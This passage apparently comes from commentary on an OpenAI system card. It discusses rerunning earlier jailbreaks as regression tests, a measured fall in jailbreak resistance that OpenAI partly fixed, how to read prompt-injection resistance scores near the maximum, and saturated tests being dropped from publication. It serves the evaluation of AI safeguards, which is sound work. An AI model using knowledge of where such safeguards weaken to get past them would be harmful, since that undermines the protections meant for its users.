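For this reason, OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on its new models. Comparison with earlier models also seems to have helped with GPT-6.2. According to OpenAI's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, the company adjusted how readily both new models refuse high-risk requests after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had fallen. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

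Used as a regression test, an old list of a few hundred stock examples can reveal a broken safeguard but is too small to detect a gradual decline. If the score on 500 distinct requests falls from 99% to 95%, failures rise from five to 25, which would rarely happen by chance. A fall to 98% means ten failures, which could easily be chance.

A high score can still be informative if the test is large and difficult. On one set of prompt injection tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and its predecessor resisted 96.23%. The scores differ by less than four percentage points, but the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of what it was. When scores are this close to the maximum, failure rates are much easier to interpret than success rates.

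The same card drops two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI may still run them privately, but readers can no longer see whether a later model does worse. Publishing results from the old tests in an appendix would take little effort and would give outsiders at least one series of scores to follow from model to model.
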